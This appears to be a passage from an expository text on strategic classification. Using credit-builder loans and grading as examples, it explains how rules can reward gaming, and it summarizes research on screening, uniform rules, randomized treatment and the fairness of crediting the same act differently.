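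The value of the restricted reward also depends on how well people know how the action would affect them. If the 30 who gain would open a line anyway, rewarding applicants without debt draws in only the other 25 applicants without debt, whose repayment doesn't change. Repayment stays at 80, so the reward produces only gaming. A reward is useful for people who would gain from an action but wouldn't otherwise take it.

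### Screening borrowers and relabeling the loan

As one of two main remedies, Burke and colleagues propose that providers market the credit builder loan to people with little installment borrowing and screen out or discourage people with more. They think even a simple rule based on whether someone has any installment debt could work.

But the rule would turn away most of the people who wanted to build credit, since more than 60% of those in the trial had at least one installment loan. That group probably includes much of the middle third, whose late payments didn't change. Burke and colleagues therefore also suggest ways to help borrowers with debt rather than exclude them. A provider could help them make their existing payments on time before offering the loan, help them manage their cash, or remind them that $50 of each $54 payment comes straight back to them.

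Just making the loan harder to get doesn't seem to deter mainly the people with little to gain from it. In the trial, people who opened a loan despite the extra step had slightly worse predicted effects than borrowers who didn't face it (p = 0.09).

The second remedy is for credit bureaus to list the loan in its own category instead of as an ordinary installment loan. Opening the loan is a good sign, because these borrowers' credit was already improving, but other lenders often treat an ordinary new loan as a sign of higher risk. With a separate category, a scoring company could estimate how much the loan should count.

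That estimate would describe the people who open the loan today. If the new category made the loan more rewarding, different people would open it, and the good sign might fade, as it did with the credit line. Burke and colleagues say the biggest open question about how far their results generalize is how changing demand would affect this signal.

### One rule for people whose effort works differently

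Screening deliberately treats people differently. Alon, Dobson and colleagues (*Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms*, 2020) study what a designer can do when everyone must face the same rule. They extend Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of studying and cheating to students who get different results from the same effort. In their example, each student has one unit of effort, and the table shows how many points that unit adds to the test and to the homework.

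| | Studying | Cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student A | 4 test, $p$ homework | 9 homework |
| Student B | $p$ test, 4 homework | 9 test |

With separate rules, the teacher could count only the test for A and only the homework for B, and both would study. With one rule, the answer depends on $p$:

- If $p = 6$, the teacher can add the two scores. Studying is worth 10 and cheating 9, so both students study.
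- If $p = 4$, no weighted sum works. The test has to count at least 1.25 times as much as the homework to keep A from cheating, and the homework 1.25 times as much as the test to keep B from cheating. But the teacher can grade on the *lower* of the two scores, which cheating can't raise.
- If $p = 1$, no rule that rewards higher scores works. By studying half the time and cheating half the time, A gets 2 on the test and 5 on the homework, which beats B's honest 1 and 4. So the rule has to give an honest A more than an honest B, or A would cheat. By the same argument it has to give an honest B more than an honest A.

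Alon and colleagues prove that such circles, in which each student can outdo the next one's honest work by cheating, are the only obstacle to a rule that works for everyone. When there is no circle, they can construct such a rule, though it may not be a weighted sum. If no rule works for everyone, finding one that works for as many people as possible is computationally hard, even with a fixed number of features, but it becomes manageable if the designer considers only weighted sums.

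The designer has to know how each kind of student's effort turns into scores. The model also uses a single list of acceptable actions for all students. Studying affects their grades differently, but studying is good and cheating is bad for all of them. A single list can't classify opening a credit line as acceptable or unacceptable if it helps one borrower and ruins another.

### Accepting only criteria that work

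In *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) allow the same step to qualify one person and not another. In their more general model, a lender chooses from a set of possible criteria and approves anyone who meets at least one. Each applicant takes the easiest route open to her, after which she may or may not be a good borrower. The lender aims to approve as many good borrowers as possible and no bad ones.

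One way to solve this is for the designer to start with all the criteria and find each person's easiest one. If meeting that criterion would leave the person unqualified, the designer drops it, because the person would also choose it from any shorter list that included it. The designer repeats this until no such criterion is left.

Suppose the hundred applicants can qualify either by opening a credit line or by taking a money-management course. The course is more work, only 40 of them could complete it, and all 40 would repay afterwards. If the lender accepts both, everyone opens a credit line, and the lender makes 60 good loans and 40 bad ones. If it accepts only the course, it makes 40 good loans and no bad ones. A lender might prefer something in between, but Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best set of criteria becomes NP-hard once some bad loans are allowed, so a fast method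 that always finds it is unlikely to exist.

The method doesn't require knowing what anyone's outcome would have been without the action. It counts a borrower as good if she repays after responding, whether or not she would have repaid anyway. One version is for a lender that starts with no information, tries different sets of criteria, and sees only which criterion each new applicant meets and whether she turns out to be qualified. This avoids the question of who gamed, which is reasonable for a lender that only wants its money back. Ahmadi and colleagues also have a linear model with scores and cutoffs, but it has no mixed effects because the same features are gaming for everyone and each feature is equally hard for everyone to change.

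*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) studies a setting where every change is real, so people who reach a new set of features become exactly as qualified as anyone else with those features. In this setting, a designer does better by being strict. Suppose students are ready for a course at a test score of 60, but the lowest-scoring ready student in the school's data got 63. If the school sets its cutoff at 63, students with 60 to 62 can study a little more and get in, and the school makes no mistakes. If it sets the cutoff at 57, some students will study just enough to score 57 and get in without being ready.

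Sharma and Sun prove that for this approach to work for a whole class of rules, regardless of how people are able to improve, the class must meet two conditions. It must be simple enough to learn from data. And whenever the data include at least one unqualified person, the class must contain a strictest rule that fits the data, meaning one that accepts only people whom every other fitting rule also accepts. They don't count it as an error when students who were already ready put in extra effort.

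The school is safe because a score of 63 means the same thing for every student. A new credit line means different things for different borrowers, so a stricter lender that required two new lines instead of one could easily cause more defaults.

### Targeting a feature that people can change

The restricted reward depends on the lender knowing who has debt. If 20 typical applicants with debt borrow from relatives to clear their balances before applying, the line improves 2 of them and harms 8. The average effect among people who *appear* to have no debt then falls from +0.50 to +0.27, which is still positive, so the lender's subgroup test does not detect the problem.

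Munro (2022), in *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic*, shows that a subgroup average therefore has to be defined for a particular rule:

$$\tau(x, \delta) = E\big[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X(\delta) = x\big],$$

where $\delta$ gives the chance of treatment for each set of features and $X(\delta)$ is what a person reports in response. In one of his examples, a shop wants to give coupons only to customers who wouldn't buy otherwise, and it identifies them by how they browse its site. Once other customers learn this, they browse the same way, and the shop loses money on people who would have paid full price.

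Without such responses, the best rule treats everyone whose subgroup gains on average and nobody else. With them, it can be better to leave some of the decision to chance. Suppose the lender hands out the credit lines itself, all applicants want one, and hiding a debt costs 60% of what a line is worth to them. An applicant with debt then hides it only if doing so raises her chance of a line by more than 60 percentage points. Here are the expected results per hundred applicants under three rules:

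| Chance of a line, reports no debt | Chance of a line, reports debt | Improved | Harmed | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 60% | 0% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 100% | 40% | 27 | 8 | 19 |

Under the first rule, everyone with debt hides it. The other two rules remove the reason to hide it. The third has the best average, but it achieves this by giving credit lines to 20 people with debt so that the rest don't hide theirs. The lender knows that these lines will harm the 20 on average. The third rule fails both the subgroup criterion and a 5% cap on harm, and the second passes both.

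Munro finds that chance isn't always useful. A plain cutoff can still be best when the people who change their features at the margin would gain from the treatment, as with customers who show off their expertise to get a product upgrade they can use. The lender can't learn which case it is in from an ordinary trial, because assigning credit lines at random gives nobody a reason to hide anything. Munro therefore proposes trying different rules in sequence and comparing the results. This takes longer, but it requires little more than the assumption that results change smoothly as the rule changes.

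Bong studies a simpler fix, which is to raise the cutoff. If everyone finds it equally easy to polish their file, the lender can admit the right people by raising the cutoff by the amount that people can add. But a common cutoff can exclude people who would benefit when polishing is easier for some groups than for others. In his example, one group can raise its apparent benefit by 0.90 and another by only 0.35. A common cutoff of 0.90 keeps out everyone whom the program would harm on average, but it also keeps out members of the second group whose true benefit is between 0 and 0.55. Separate cutoffs of 0.90 and 0.35 would admit the right people from both groups. These results assume that effects are linear, that the cost function has a particular form, and that polishing the file never changes how much a person benefits.

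### Crediting the same act differently

Many people would call separate cutoffs for each group unfair, and such cutoffs may be illegal if the groups differ by race or sex. For this reason, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, assume that an institution has to publish a single rule. They find that when changing one's features is easier for one group, the institution's best single rule wrongly accepts some members of that group and wrongly rejects some members of the other. Subsidizing the second group can lead the institution to choose a rule that leaves both groups worse off and improves only the institution's accuracy. In their model, changing features never makes anyone more qualified, so a subsidy for something that does, such as tutoring, might work better.

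Restricting the reward by debt is different from restricting it by membership in a protected group, because debt directly affects whether someone can afford another payment. Even so, 5 of the 50 applicants with debt can fairly complain. They would open the same line on the same terms as their neighbors and repay because of it, but they would get no points because people with debt do worse on average. If the lender avoids this complaint by rewarding everyone, it treats applicants equally but encourages 20 people to open a line that leads them to default.

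Requiring one rule for everyone doesn't prevent a designer from crediting the same act differently for different people. "A new credit line earns points if the applicant has no debt" applies to every applicant, but only those without debt can earn the points. Many ordinary rules work this way. When a teacher grades on the lower of two scores, an extra point on the test helps only students whose test score is the lower one. Burke and colleagues note that FICO says the weight of the categories in its score can vary from person to person.

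It is better to ask whether the lender has a good reason for the difference and whether the people who lose by it can earn the points another way. Debt is a good reason if a trial shows that the line harms borrowers who already have debt. It would be harder to defend if it mainly stood in for race or neighborhood. To give these borrowers another way to earn the points, the lender could use the staged approach that Burke and colleagues suggest, and count a new line once the applicant has kept up with her existing payments for, say, six months. The 5 who would gain could then earn the points too, but too late to help much if they need the line to get through this month.
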